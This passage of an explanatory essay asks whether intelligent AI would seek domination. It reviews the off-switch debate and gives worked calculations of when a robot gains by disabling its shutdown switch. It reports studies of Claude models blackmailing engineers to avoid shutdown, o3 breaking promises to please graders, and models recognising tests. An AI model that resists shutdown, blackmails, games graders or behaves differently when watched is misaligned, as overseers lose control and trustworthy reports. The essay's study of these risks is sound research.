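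LeCun's two remaining points concern whether the machine would win. He wrote that even the most intelligent machine is limited by physics and open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person. He also wrote that a second machine built solely to neutralise a rogue one would beat it every time, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. If he is right, q is high. The virus example does show that intelligence is no guarantee of safety, but the claim about specialists is much weaker, since a defender built for one kind of attack may be useless against another. Bengio took Russell to be worried that defensive robots would carry weapons and could be misaligned themselves. LeCun replied that they would be police rather than soldiers, with jurisdiction over AI systems only.

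He added that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones, arguing that otherwise non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate. Bostrom's taxpayer example is a reason to doubt this as a general rule. People file tax returns for purely instrumental reasons, but they do it reliably because so much else depends on it. How hard an agent pursues an instrumental goal should depend on how much it gains by achieving it, and a solitary ape may gain very little from dominating other apes.

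### Is attacking people worth the risk?

Zador questioned whether switching off the human is the best solution. He argued that a robot that isn't all-powerful would risk retaliation, perhaps from protector robots at least as well armed as itself, while an all-powerful one would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around the off switch. He estimated that killing everyone would be the best plan in almost no scenarios.

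Russell replied sarcastically that Zador was telling him 2 + 2 isn't 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. He said that pressing the button was the best plan in the model as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody could ever switch off was one of the things he wanted to prevent. Zador answered that someone asked to find X and Y that add up to 4 could offer 642 and −638, but that this would hardly be a natural solution.

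Zador's argument is about q, and it is stronger in some rows of the table than in others. For one coffee he is clearly right, because no attack on armed and suspicious people has a 99 percent chance of success. For 1,000 coffees, an attack with a 20 percent chance of success is still worth trying, because it yields 200 coffees on average, compared with 99 without it.

Zador's argument about violence is stronger. The robot has no desire for violence and will pick the method least likely to fail, and killing people invites the retaliation he describes. But that makes quiet sabotage more attractive. If a failed attempt would go unnoticed, the robot loses nothing by trying even a hopeless plan. Zador offers the force field as a reason not to worry about murder, but it is a way of taking control from people without hurting any of them.

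### Who would give a machine the wrong goal?

Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the thread, asked why anyone would build machines that weren't aligned with human values. Russell replied, "That's what we are doing, all the time." In what he calls the standard model of AI, the designer writes down a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. His examples included social media systems that maximised clicks.

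LeCun, who worked at Facebook, said that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. Russell thought this proved his own case. He argued that Facebook had stopped because the objective was wrong, after building it into a system that reached billions of people for hours every day. LeCun found this unremarkable, since people had corrected the bad side effects after they emerged.

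The example supports both of them. It shows that capable engineers do give powerful systems bad objectives, which LeCun had said would take remarkable stupidity, and that such errors can be corrected. But Facebook's ranking software had no plan for dealing with its engineers, so its q was effectively 1, and the ease of fixing it is weak evidence that a system that could plan would be as easy to fix.

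LeCun also argued that something has to be explicitly designed as an existential threat to be one. Russell offered fossil-fuel companies as a counterexample. Nobody created them to endanger humanity, but he said that they pursued the fixed objective of maximising profit, foresaw global warming five decades ago and outmanoeuvred everyone else.

By the end, LeCun listed much that they agreed on. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a set of incentives, so objectives must be open to change, and people must change them when harm appears. He thought the remaining issue was the risk of accidentally building a system with a bad objective that could not be changed and enough power to threaten everyone. He rated that risk as low and said it was pointless to argue about it when no design for an autonomous intelligent machine was in sight.

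Bengio, who acted as a moderator, suggested that a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem satisfied LeCun and Zador but not Russell. Bengio himself worried that smarter agents find it easier to exploit flaws in their objectives and that each flaw does more damage, so people have less time to react.

### The same goal with more ability

Bengio's worry can be put in terms of q. Suppose two robots each have an order for 1,000 coffees. The clumsy one would fail to disable the switch 95 times in 100, so it can expect to deliver 50 coffees if it tries and 99 if it leaves the switch alone, and it leaves the switch alone. The capable one would fail only half the time, so it can expect to deliver 500 if it tries, and it goes ahead. Both robots want only to get coffee delivered, so the difference in their conduct comes entirely from ability.

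This fits Pinker's distinction between intelligence and motivation, but it removes much of the comfort he draws from it. Greater intelligence can change what an agent does without giving it any new desires. A developer who had watched the clumsy robot make peaceful deliveries for years would therefore learn little about how the capable one would behave. Bostrom adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that it could disable the switch.

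Greater ability can also weaken the reason for sabotage, because people have less cause to switch off a robot that does its job well. If the risk of being switched off before each delivery falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, the robot can expect to deliver about 952 of the 1,000 coffees without any sabotage. Sabotage then increases the expected number of deliveries only if its chance of failure, q, is below about 5 percent. Better guards would also keep q high. The calculation assumes an agent that cares about one thing and weighs every plan by it. Mathematicians have since tried to prove how far the result extends beyond such simple cases, and critics dispute what their theorems establish. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI systems act this way.

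### Machines that are unsure what people want

Russell's remedy is to drop the fixed objective. He said there was no hope of working out the right values in advance and putting them into the machine. He thinks a machine should instead be uncertain about what people want and avoid interfering with parts of the world whose value to people is unclear.

Uncertainty of this kind gives the robot a reason to leave the switch alone. Suppose the robot could rebuild the kitchen so that coffee arrives faster. It assigns a 60 percent chance that the owner would be pleased, worth 10 points, and a 40 percent chance that the owner would hate it, worth −10. If it disables the switch and goes ahead, its expected score is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it leaves the switch working and the owner stops it whenever the plan is bad, its expected score is 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. The switch is now worth 4 points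 to the robot, because the owner has information that the robot lacks.

The benefit of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes surer that its plan is good. If the owner makes the wrong call with probability e, leaving the switch alone is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot does better to defer unless the owner is wrong more than 40 percent of the time. If the robot is 99 percent sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10e, so it does better to go ahead if the owner is wrong more than 1 percent of the time. A machine that learns quickly may not stay uncertain for long, and if it becomes certain of something false, it will again have a fixed objective that is wrong.

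Russell also advised against using reinforcement learning (training by reward) with a fixed objective in systems that deal with people. He argued that such a system would learn to manipulate people to raise its score.

### Bengio's machine without goals

In 2019 Bengio thought it reasonable to expect a solution. He told Wiblin in an April 2026 interview that he had read Russell's book that year but had assumed the danger was so distant that people would enjoy the benefits of AI long before it arrived. He had also wanted to feel good about his work. After ChatGPT came out, he said, love for his children made it impossible to keep ignoring the danger.

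Bengio's remedy goes further than Russell's. Because agents with goals may acquire dangerous subgoals, he proposes building a system that has no goals at all. In *AI Scientists*, he had warned that an agent told to cure cancer could be expected to develop a subgoal of not being turned off, and might use deception to achieve it. At LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, he is developing a system called Scientist AI. Its core is a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a given statement is true.

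Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the Predictor would learn from much the same text as today's language models, but with labels. Most sentences are labelled as things somebody said, and a much smaller set, such as proven theorems and scientific measurements, is labelled as fact. The system must then find the explanation that best accounts for all of it. When it reads that the Earth is flat, it has to estimate both whether that is true and why a person might say it, and the better explanation is that a group of people holds a false belief. Unlike a language model, which learns what people would say next, the Predictor is supposed to learn what is true without picking up the speakers' aims.

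The safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) depends on a condition called consequence-invariance, which means that training must not reward the Predictor for what happens after somebody uses its answers. The coffee robot disables the switch because later coffees count towards its score, but under this condition nothing that follows from the Predictor's answers counts towards its score.

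They then prove a bound. Call a Predictor dangerous if it would cause some specified harm with more than a set probability, even with a safety filter in place. In simplified notation,

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those that do about equally well on the training objective, before training favours any of them. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If one in a trillion were dangerous and training could multiply the share a thousandfold, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion. These figures are illustrative, and the bound is reassuring only if the real values are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, which are unlikely to arise by chance, and that C is modest because training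 never rewards such answers. The theorem proves neither claim, and the paper gives requirements for labelling the data but no finished method for doing it.

One objection is that accuracy is itself a goal, so a system pursuing it might seize more computers or make the world simpler and easier to predict. According to the paper, this would require training to favour Predictors whose answers had changed the world to their advantage, which the rules forbid. Even the choice between saved versions of the model must depend only on the fixed data.

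Another critique, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, questions whether a system can learn what causes what without acting, since correlations alone don't establish causes. The difficulty is real but smaller than it looks, because the planned data include results from experiments people have already run.

The most awkward objection is that a predictor can easily become an agent. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the idea, pointed out that a program for rating chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as somebody plays the moves it rates highest. Bengio accepts this and now plans to make use of it. At first, the Predictor would check the actions of other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would assess the likely benefits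 and harms before the agent installed it. Later, ordinary program code around the Predictor would query it for the action most likely to achieve a user's goal safely, and then take that action.

The 2026 guarantee covers only the Predictor. The paper expressly excludes deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor, both of which reintroduce somebody's goal. Bengio told Wiblin that he now considers a dictatorship built with AI probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he believes he has found a way to prevent the latter.

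### Should AI have goals?

In February 2026 Bengio and LeCun disagreed publicly about whether AI systems should have goals. By LeCun's account, Bengio told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI systems should be modelled on an idealised human scientist and make predictions without any goal, because goals would give them drives and desires. LeCun replied in a post that the blog entry *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that no system can do anything useful without an objective, and that engineers should build AI that can pursue only the goals people set for it, within safety guardrails that it must obey.

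Bengio and LeCun disagree partly over the word "objective". Bengio's Predictor has an objective in LeCun's sense, because training pushes it towards the most accurate probabilities, but it is meant to have no preference about how the world turns out. A weather model also has an objective without such a preference, and it is useful. LeCun is right, however, that anything that acts needs some way of ranking outcomes, and Bengio's planned agent would get one from its user.

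LeCun and Bengio agree that today's language models are unsafe, partly for the same reason. LeCun wrote that such models have no objectives and "merely emulate the humans" whose text they learned from. Bengio also blames imitation, but he told 80,000 Hours that reinforcement learning is at fault too, because training systems to pursue goals also gives them instrumental goals.

The two designs differ in where they put the goal. LeCun would build the goal and the guardrails into one planning system, while Bengio would keep the goal outside and have a Predictor with no stake in the result judge each action. Both designs have to cope with errors in predicting harm, because a search through enough plans will turn up some that are wrongly judged harmless. Bengio raised this problem himself, comparing it to the way people find prompts that trick chatbots into breaking their rules. He proposes that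 the Predictor should also estimate how reliable its own probabilities are, and reject the question when they aren't reliable enough.

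## The view that training or competition can put the drive in

A third position in the dispute is that training or competition could give a machine a drive to dominate, even without natural selection or deliberate design. Developers train a neural network to predict human writing, adjust it further with examples and rewards, and then keep or discard the result, rather than writing its motives line by line. On this view, an AI system's motives depend on the writing, the rewards and the competition that shaped it, and each of these could favour rivalry or a taste for control.

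This view goes further than instrumental convergence, because training could in principle make an AI want control for its own sake, much as evolution may have done with people.

### Imitating human writing

After its first stage of training, a language model has no personality of its own. It continues whatever text it receives, and to do that well it learns to mimic the kind of person who would have written it. In February 2024 a Reddit user told Microsoft's chatbot Copilot that its new name was SupremacyAGI and that the law required people to worship it. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* reports a typical response: "I am your superior and your master." The chatbot threatened another user with torture and death. Microsoft patched the problem within days.

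The prompt described a tyrant, and the model played one. A different prompt would have produced a deferential character, so the episode shows only how easily a model can take on a domineering one. The character a model defaults to when the prompt doesn't ask for a tyrant matters more, and Anthropic has some evidence about this.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown in fictional test scenarios. They considered whether the training for good conduct or for skills had rewarded such behaviour by mistake, or whether the safety training had left a gap. They settled mainly on the last explanation. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the test the model acted on its own with software tools. They think Claude took the prompt in this unfamiliar setting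 as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act, an expectation it had probably learned from science fiction.

Two results fit this explanation. The model behaved much worse when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude. It behaved better after the researchers trained it on newly written stories about admirable AIs, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger set of such stories, together with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act), cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. This shows that training a model on text about AI characters changes how it acts. It doesn't prove that science fiction caused the bad behavior, since training can reduce a behavior whatever caused it.

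A little training on one behaviour can also bring out other traits. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts how Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code. The model then recommended theft and violence as ways to make money, and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In a follow-up, a model that had learned to use nineteenth-century names for birds began to express nineteenth-century views about women. Such traits tend to occur together in human writing, so training on one of them may bring out the others. A company that trained an AI to be ruthless in negotiations might therefore make it ruthless in other situations too.

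### Reinforcing whatever earned reward

Imitation gives a model many possible habits, and reinforcement learning then changes how often each one appears. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* gives the example of an AI with a circuit that makes it grab trash when trash is near. If grabbing earns reward, training strengthens that circuit. Because reward depends on behaviour, training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, including things the developers never had in mind.

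Suppose an office agent asks permission before each big step in half of its attempts and simply goes ahead in the other half. Going ahead finishes the task 60 percent of the time. Asking finishes it 40 percent of the time, because some of the people it asks are at lunch. The developer rewards finished tasks and nothing else. If a round of training makes every successful attempt 10 percent more likely and every failed one 10 percent less likely, the share of attempts in which the agent goes ahead becomes

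0.5 × (0.6 × 1.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.51

It has risen by a percentage point, although nobody rewarded going ahead as such. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that such changes follow the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average value of a trait changes under natural selection. In its simplest form,

change in the average level of a trait = Cov(ω, s)

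where s is how much of the trait an attempt shows and ω is the factor by which training has changed that attempt's probability. Cov is their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. In the office example it is 0.51 − 1 × 0.5, or 0.01. (The full equation has a second term for cases where the same attempt would get a different trait score after the update.)

If training only made particular successful attempts more likely, the rate of going ahead would level off at 60 percent, its share of the successes. A neural network can exceed that share because it may learn the general habit of going ahead. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a note such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In the runs where at least half the notes were right, the model ended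 up following almost every wrong note in a separate test.

A trait can spread this way only if the model already shows it sometimes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes a formula from population genetics to predict how fast a behaviour's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that an attempt shows it) will change:

speed is proportional to g × π × (1 − π)

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour and g is how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. By this formula, a behaviour found in 1 percent of attempts starts to spread about 25 times more slowly than one found in half of them. Human writing supplies the model's starting habits. If the model has picked up even a faint tendency to manoeuvre for control, reward can strengthen it.

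Varied training gives a further advantage to habits that help with many kinds of task. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 practice tasks, split evenly among ten kinds. A trick that suits one kind has 1,000 chances to earn reward, but with a thousand kinds it would have only ten. A habit that helps everywhere, such as working out what the grader will reward, has 10,000 chances in both cases. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a toy model, in which reward-seeking prevails if there is enough variety, even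 when it starts out very rare. Collecting money, passwords or helpers might be just as widely useful, as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect, but whether training strengthened that habit would depend on how often the tasks rewarded it.

### Learning to please the grader

The most direct evidence concerns graders, the automated processes that score a model's work. A model aiming for a high score behaves just like one aiming to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two aims by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. They used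 training because a model might disbelieve such claims in a prompt or suspect a test. Then they gave both copies a coding task that forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the work.

The models were snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at skills and included no safety training.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise, believing the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
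|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A similar trend appeared, on average across 14 coding tests, even for minor choices such as which quotation marks to use. Later snapshots of o3 sided more with the grader against users or developers. The snapshots differed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, which suggests that training had made o3 more responsive to graders, not to authority in general. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's wishes from 33 to 86 percentage points.

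A model can seek reward without cheating, as Meinke (2026) explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. It might notice that it could rig a test, but do honest work only because it thinks a grader would probably catch the cheating.

The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning or too narrow a kind, but it is also possible that something about o3's training was unusual.

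None of these studies measures a wish to dominate. Højmark and colleagues measured deference to a grader, Kutasov and colleagues measured misconduct in invented dilemmas, and van der Weij's framework covers traits of any kind. A model that always defers to its grader is arguably closer to the submissive machine LeCun hopes for than to a despot. But because it submits to the grader, it may stop behaving well if the grading becomes poor. Højmark and colleagues add that a model could also seek approval in order to avoid modification or gain influence later, and their method doesn't distinguish such a model from one that seeks approval for its own sake.

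Getting from there to ambition takes another step. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that one copy of a system might pick up an ambitious long-term goal, by chance or because somebody gave it an ambitious task, and pass the goal to other copies through shared memory. This is conjecture, and an experiment by Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that bad habits spread so readily. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, they trained a version of Claude on the worst practice environments they could find. It cheated inventively on graded tasks, but refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the open internet. However, it could be persuaded to do such things if the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was clearly visible.

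### Keeping the systems that win

Whatever developers train AI systems to do, people still choose which ones to keep. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, and that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards others. AI agents that pursue their own interests with little regard for people might therefore be more likely to persist. Companies, customers and armies could select such agents without intending to.

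A firm might use a purchasing agent that asks a manager before every large order, or one that places such orders without asking. If firms using the second kind did so much better that the ratio of the second kind to the first grew by 20 percent a quarter, the second kind would go from one agent in a hundred to a majority in six and a half years. This could happen even if no firm wanted AI to have more control and the agent wanted nothing beyond its purchases.

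Hendrycks's word "selfish" can mislead. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, uses it for traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. That includes the traits of an AI that helps people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to interpret, even though such an AI might have no wish for influence. The argument is therefore much better as an explanation of how people could lose control than as evidence that machines would want it. Selection could favour the desire itself if systems that wanted to persist could act on that wish, by copying themselves or by persuading people to keep them. But while people do the choosing, buyers have reason to reject a model that alarms them.

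People in the industry already argue about the pressure to hand decisions to AI. *Being Against Handoverism*, a roundup of that debate, quotes roon, an OpenAI employee, as saying that betting on the machine future has been the best predictor of organisations' success in recent decades, and that organisations converge on giving more of themselves to it. Boaz Barak argued that people should keep control and could use some AI systems to monitor others. According to the roundup, this would require a cap on the rate of progress that he doesn't know how to set.

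### Breeding for obedience

A defender of LeCun can accept that selection shapes AI and still deny that it will favour domination. Breeders have selected animals for thousands of years and produced many docile ones. Developers similarly choose the data, the rewards and which model to release, and most customers want an assistant that does as they ask.

The comparison describes the mechanism well. The Price equation applies whether a predator or a farmer does the selecting, and developers have had some success in selecting for good conduct. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as truthfulness, concern for human well-being and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*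 reports that this made up only a small share of the training, yet the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health questions alone also improved results on tests of cheating and deception, and the gains withstood hostile prompts better than the baseline model's conduct did.

The effect of training against misconduct depends greatly on the examples developers use. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations much like those in their test, but misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples included the AI's ethical reasons for refusing, it fell to about 3 percent, and more data brought it to about 1 percent. They then used conversations less similar to the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. This worked as well with a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better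 on a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like the test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

Darwin wrote that a breeder who keeps selecting for one peculiarity "will almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure". The office agent that stops asking permission is an example, since its developer was selecting for finished work.

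Training also differs from breeding because a capable model may work out what its graders want, whereas a puppy can't work out that gentle puppies get to breed. In a trial that Højmark and colleagues describe, GPT-5.5 recognised the setup as a test and submitted the code that users were supposed to prefer. They warn that training against a fault may then teach a model only what graders reward in particular settings. Low rates of cheating are therefore hard to interpret. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated only 0.8 percent of the time across 25 scenarios designed by the company Gray Swan, while models from several other developers cheated at least 10 percent of the time. The low figure is good news about cheating, but a model that behaved well only because it expected a grader could also have achieved it.

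Domestication also began with animals that people could fence in, outwit and kill, so a breeder's mistakes were seldom disastrous. And breeders don't always want docility. They have bred dogs to guard and to fight, and an army choosing between AI systems might favour similar qualities.

### Mothers instead of assistants

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said that trying to keep machines permanently subservient won't work, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. He thought a superintelligent AI could control people with the digital equivalent of sweets, as an adult controls a three-year-old. He instead proposes "AI mothers rather than AI assistants" (TechCentral.ie, 2026), because you can fire an assistant but not your mother.

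Hinton proposes giving AI maternal instincts, and his example of a less intelligent being guiding a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, presents the proposal as a counterweight to AI's goal to "get more control". Hinton has kept returning to the idea. In a later talk, covered in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, he said that an AI with maternal instincts would want people to be happy and to realise their "full but rather limited potential", and that only such AIs would protect people from rogue ones.

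The proposal, like LeCun's idea of hardwiring submission, assumes that developers can train a social drive into a machine. If they can, the same kind of training could also instil rivalry, on purpose or by accident. The results from Anthropic and OpenAI modestly support the assumption, because in both cases a small amount of training improved behaviour quite broadly. But an AI that cares about people and an AI that has learned that graders like caring answers could pass the same tests.

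The training would leave problems even if it worked. Mothers favour their own children, sometimes at other children's expense, and it isn't obvious whom an AI would favour if one company or government had trained it. Mothers also overrule their children for the children's own good. Children eventually grow up, but people would remain under the machines' authority for as long as the machines were cleverer. Someone who objects to being ruled by AI may not be reassured by its good intentions.

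Hinton recommends an AI that, like a mother, nobody can fire, but this is also a weakness. Anthropic found the blackmail in Claude 4 and changed how it trained later models. It could not count on doing the same with an AI that had the power to refuse and was sure it knew what was best for everyone.

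## Whether more intelligent people want power more

LeCun says that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate, even among humans. Psychologists can check the claim about humans because they have given ability tests and personality questionnaires to the same people for decades. "Nothing" is a slight exaggeration, since people who score higher on ability tests describe themselves as a little more inclined to take charge. But the link is so weak that it isn't surprising when a very intelligent person has no desire to lead.

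### Taking charge

*Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) contains the largest collection of results. It uses meta-analysis, which combines many studies into one weighted average. Across 159 samples with 418,630 people, dominance as a personality trait correlated with general mental ability at 0.09, or 0.11 after correction for measurement error.

The correction is needed because tests and questionnaires are noisy. Someone who takes the same test twice will usually get two different scores, and this random variation hides part of any real relation. The standard formula is

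corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the test × reliability of the questionnaire)

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't noise. If the ability test had a reliability of 0.90 and the dominance questionnaire 0.75, for example, the square root would be 0.82, and 0.09 would become 0.11.

More than four-fifths of the 418,630 people came from one survey, Project Talent, which tested American high-school students in 1960. Stanek and Ones therefore repeated the analysis without it in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*. The corrected correlation was almost the same, at 0.10, based on 158 samples with 64,083 people. But results varied considerably across settings and questionnaires. Stanek and Ones estimate that 80 percent of the true correlations lie between −0.03 and 0.24, so more intelligent people are noticeably more dominant in some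 groups but not in others.

Dominance also correlates more strongly with some abilities than with others. Its correlation with fluid reasoning, which is skill at solving unfamiliar problems, is only 0.06. *Of Anchors & Sails*, the book these tables come from, reports higher correlations with two kinds of fluency, producing many ideas quickly (0.16) and producing words quickly (0.14). If intelligence itself made people want to be in charge, we would expect dominance to correlate at least as strongly with reasoning as with fluency. Perhaps fluent people speak up more in groups, and so come to see themselves as people who take charge.

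Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022), in *Personality and Intelligence*, found an even weaker link. They pooled 272 studies with 162,636 people, but accepted only four widely used questionnaires. Three of these measure assertiveness, and its correlations with intelligence were 0.04, −0.01 and 0.01. Those figures are uncorrected, so the fair comparison is with the 0.09 that Stanek and Ones found before correction.

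The gap probably comes from what each team counted as dominance. Stanek and Ones sorted scales from many questionnaires into categories. They gave assertiveness its own category, where the correlation with intelligence is −0.03, based on only 2,061 people. Anglim and colleagues had objected to similar sorting in Stanek's doctoral thesis because it can combine scales that differ in important ways. Their own method avoids this problem but leaves out many older questionnaires that measured dominance directly. With either method, the average correlation is between zero and about 0.1.

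### What a correlation of 0.11 amounts to

Consider a woman whose ability is 2 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to an IQ of 130. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and about 2.3 percent of people are more than 2 above it.) If both traits follow bell curves, her expected dominance is

0.11 × 2 = 0.22 standard deviations above average

People of her ability still vary almost as much in dominance as everyone else does. Their standard deviation is √(1 − 0.11²), or 0.994. To be among the most dominant 2.3 percent of the population, she would have to exceed what one expects of her by

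(2 − 0.22) / 0.994 = 1.79 standard deviations

About 3.7 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so that is her chance of being highly dominant, compared with 2.3 percent for someone picked at random. Very intelligent people are therefore about 60 percent more likely to be highly dominant, but about 96 out of 100 of them are not. The prediction is equally weak in the other direction, since a man 2 standard deviations above average in dominance has an expected IQ of about 103.

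*Of Anchors & Sails* uses a rule of thumb that a correlation around 0.10 is small but may matter in the long run. For example, someone who is slightly more inclined to speak first at every meeting for thirty years may end up with a very different career. Whether intelligent people end up in charge more often is a separate question from whether they want power more.

### Ambition, manipulation and kindness

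People who take charge of practical tasks, such as an office move, can score high on dominance questionnaires, as can people who enjoy giving orders. Other scales measure the unpleasant side of wanting power more directly, and some measure traits that might restrain it. The figures below are from Stanek and Ones and are corrected for measurement error.

| Trait | Correlation with general mental ability | Samples and people behind that figure | Correlation with fluid reasoning |
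|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 0.11 | 159 samples, 418,630 people | 0.06 |
| Ambition | 0.06 | 78 samples, 46,473 people | −0.04 |
| Narcissism | 0.03 | 15 samples, 8,609 people | 0.11 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.01 | 17 samples, 3,247 people | 0.20 |
| Grandiosity and intimidation | −0.11 | 8 samples, 4,245 people | −0.35 |
| Modesty | −0.13 | 21 samples, 18,561 people | −0.05 |
| Cooperation | 0.00 | 22 samples, 9,513 people | −0.03 |
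| Compassion | 0.26 | 17 samples, 357,568 people | −0.07 |

The figure for grandiosity and intimidation is about the same size as the one for dominance, but negative. More intelligent people are slightly more likely to take charge and slightly less likely to boast and threaten. The second finding supports LeCun's side of the argument, but it is based on a hundredth as many people as the first. The −0.35 for fluid reasoning comes from a single sample of 60 people, so it is very weak evidence.

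Ambition hardly correlates with intelligence on average, but the results vary between studies even more than those for dominance. Stanek and Ones estimate that 80 percent of the true correlations lie between −0.16 and 0.29. One of the questionnaires that Anglim and colleagues used measures greed avoidance, a lack of interest in wealth, luxury and status. Greed avoidance correlated with intelligence at 0.06, so if anything the more intelligent people cared slightly less about these things.

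The results for Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate others without much regard for morals, are mixed. Stanek and Ones found that it has no relation to general mental ability but correlates at 0.20 with fluid reasoning. The 0.20 comes from only three samples with 1,070 people in total, but they also found a correlation of 0.13, based on 72,153 people, with induction, a part of fluid reasoning that involves working out the rule behind a pattern. These two correlations are the best support for the argument that intelligence makes people more manipulative.

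However, another scale in the same tables shows the opposite pattern. People who describe themselves as not manipulative score slightly higher on fluid reasoning (0.09) and induction (0.08), each based on more than 70,000 people. The two scales must therefore measure somewhat different things, and the data don't support a firm claim in either direction.

Psychologists often group Machiavellianism with narcissism and psychopathy as the "dark triad", three traits that share a disregard for other people and a tendency to dominate them. Some researchers have supposed that people with these traits must be clever, since elaborate manipulation seems to require it. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* tested this idea using 143 studies. Machiavellianism and narcissism each correlated with intelligence at about 0.02, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and psychopathy at −0.08.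 An earlier review by O'Boyle and colleagues, *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (2013), also found almost no relationship.

The small negative correlation between intelligence and psychopathy comes mainly from psychopathy's impulsive and criminal side. Superficial charm, manipulation and a grandiose view of oneself had no relation to intelligence. Combining the raw data from seven of the studies, with 966 people, gave a much stronger correlation of −0.32. But many of these people had high psychopathy scores, and the paper gives more weight to the full set of studies. It also found no sign of a nonlinear relationship, such as the most psychopathic people being unusually bright.

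Brilliant manipulators like those in fiction therefore do exist, at about the rate one would expect if intelligence and manipulativeness were independent. This fits the orthogonality thesis.

Compassion has the largest correlation in the table, but it depends on a single sample, Project Talent. Stanek and Ones weight each sample by its size, and Project Talent has 354,547 people, while the other sixteen samples have 3,021 between them. Without Project Talent the correlation is −0.01. Anglim and colleagues found 0.10 on one questionnaire and 0.01 on another. The correlation between compassion and fluid reasoning, which doesn't include Project Talent, is −0.07 across 41,967 people. Something about the American teenagers in Project Talent, or the questions they answered in 1960, produced a strong result that other studies have not reproduced. The human evidence therefore gives little support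 to the hope that a more intelligent machine would be kinder because of its intelligence.

### Favouring hierarchy between groups

Someone might want to dominate through a group instead of in person. Psychologists measure this with social dominance orientation (SDO). In *Social dominance orientation*, Pratto describes it as how far a person opposes equality between groups and supports some groups dominating others.

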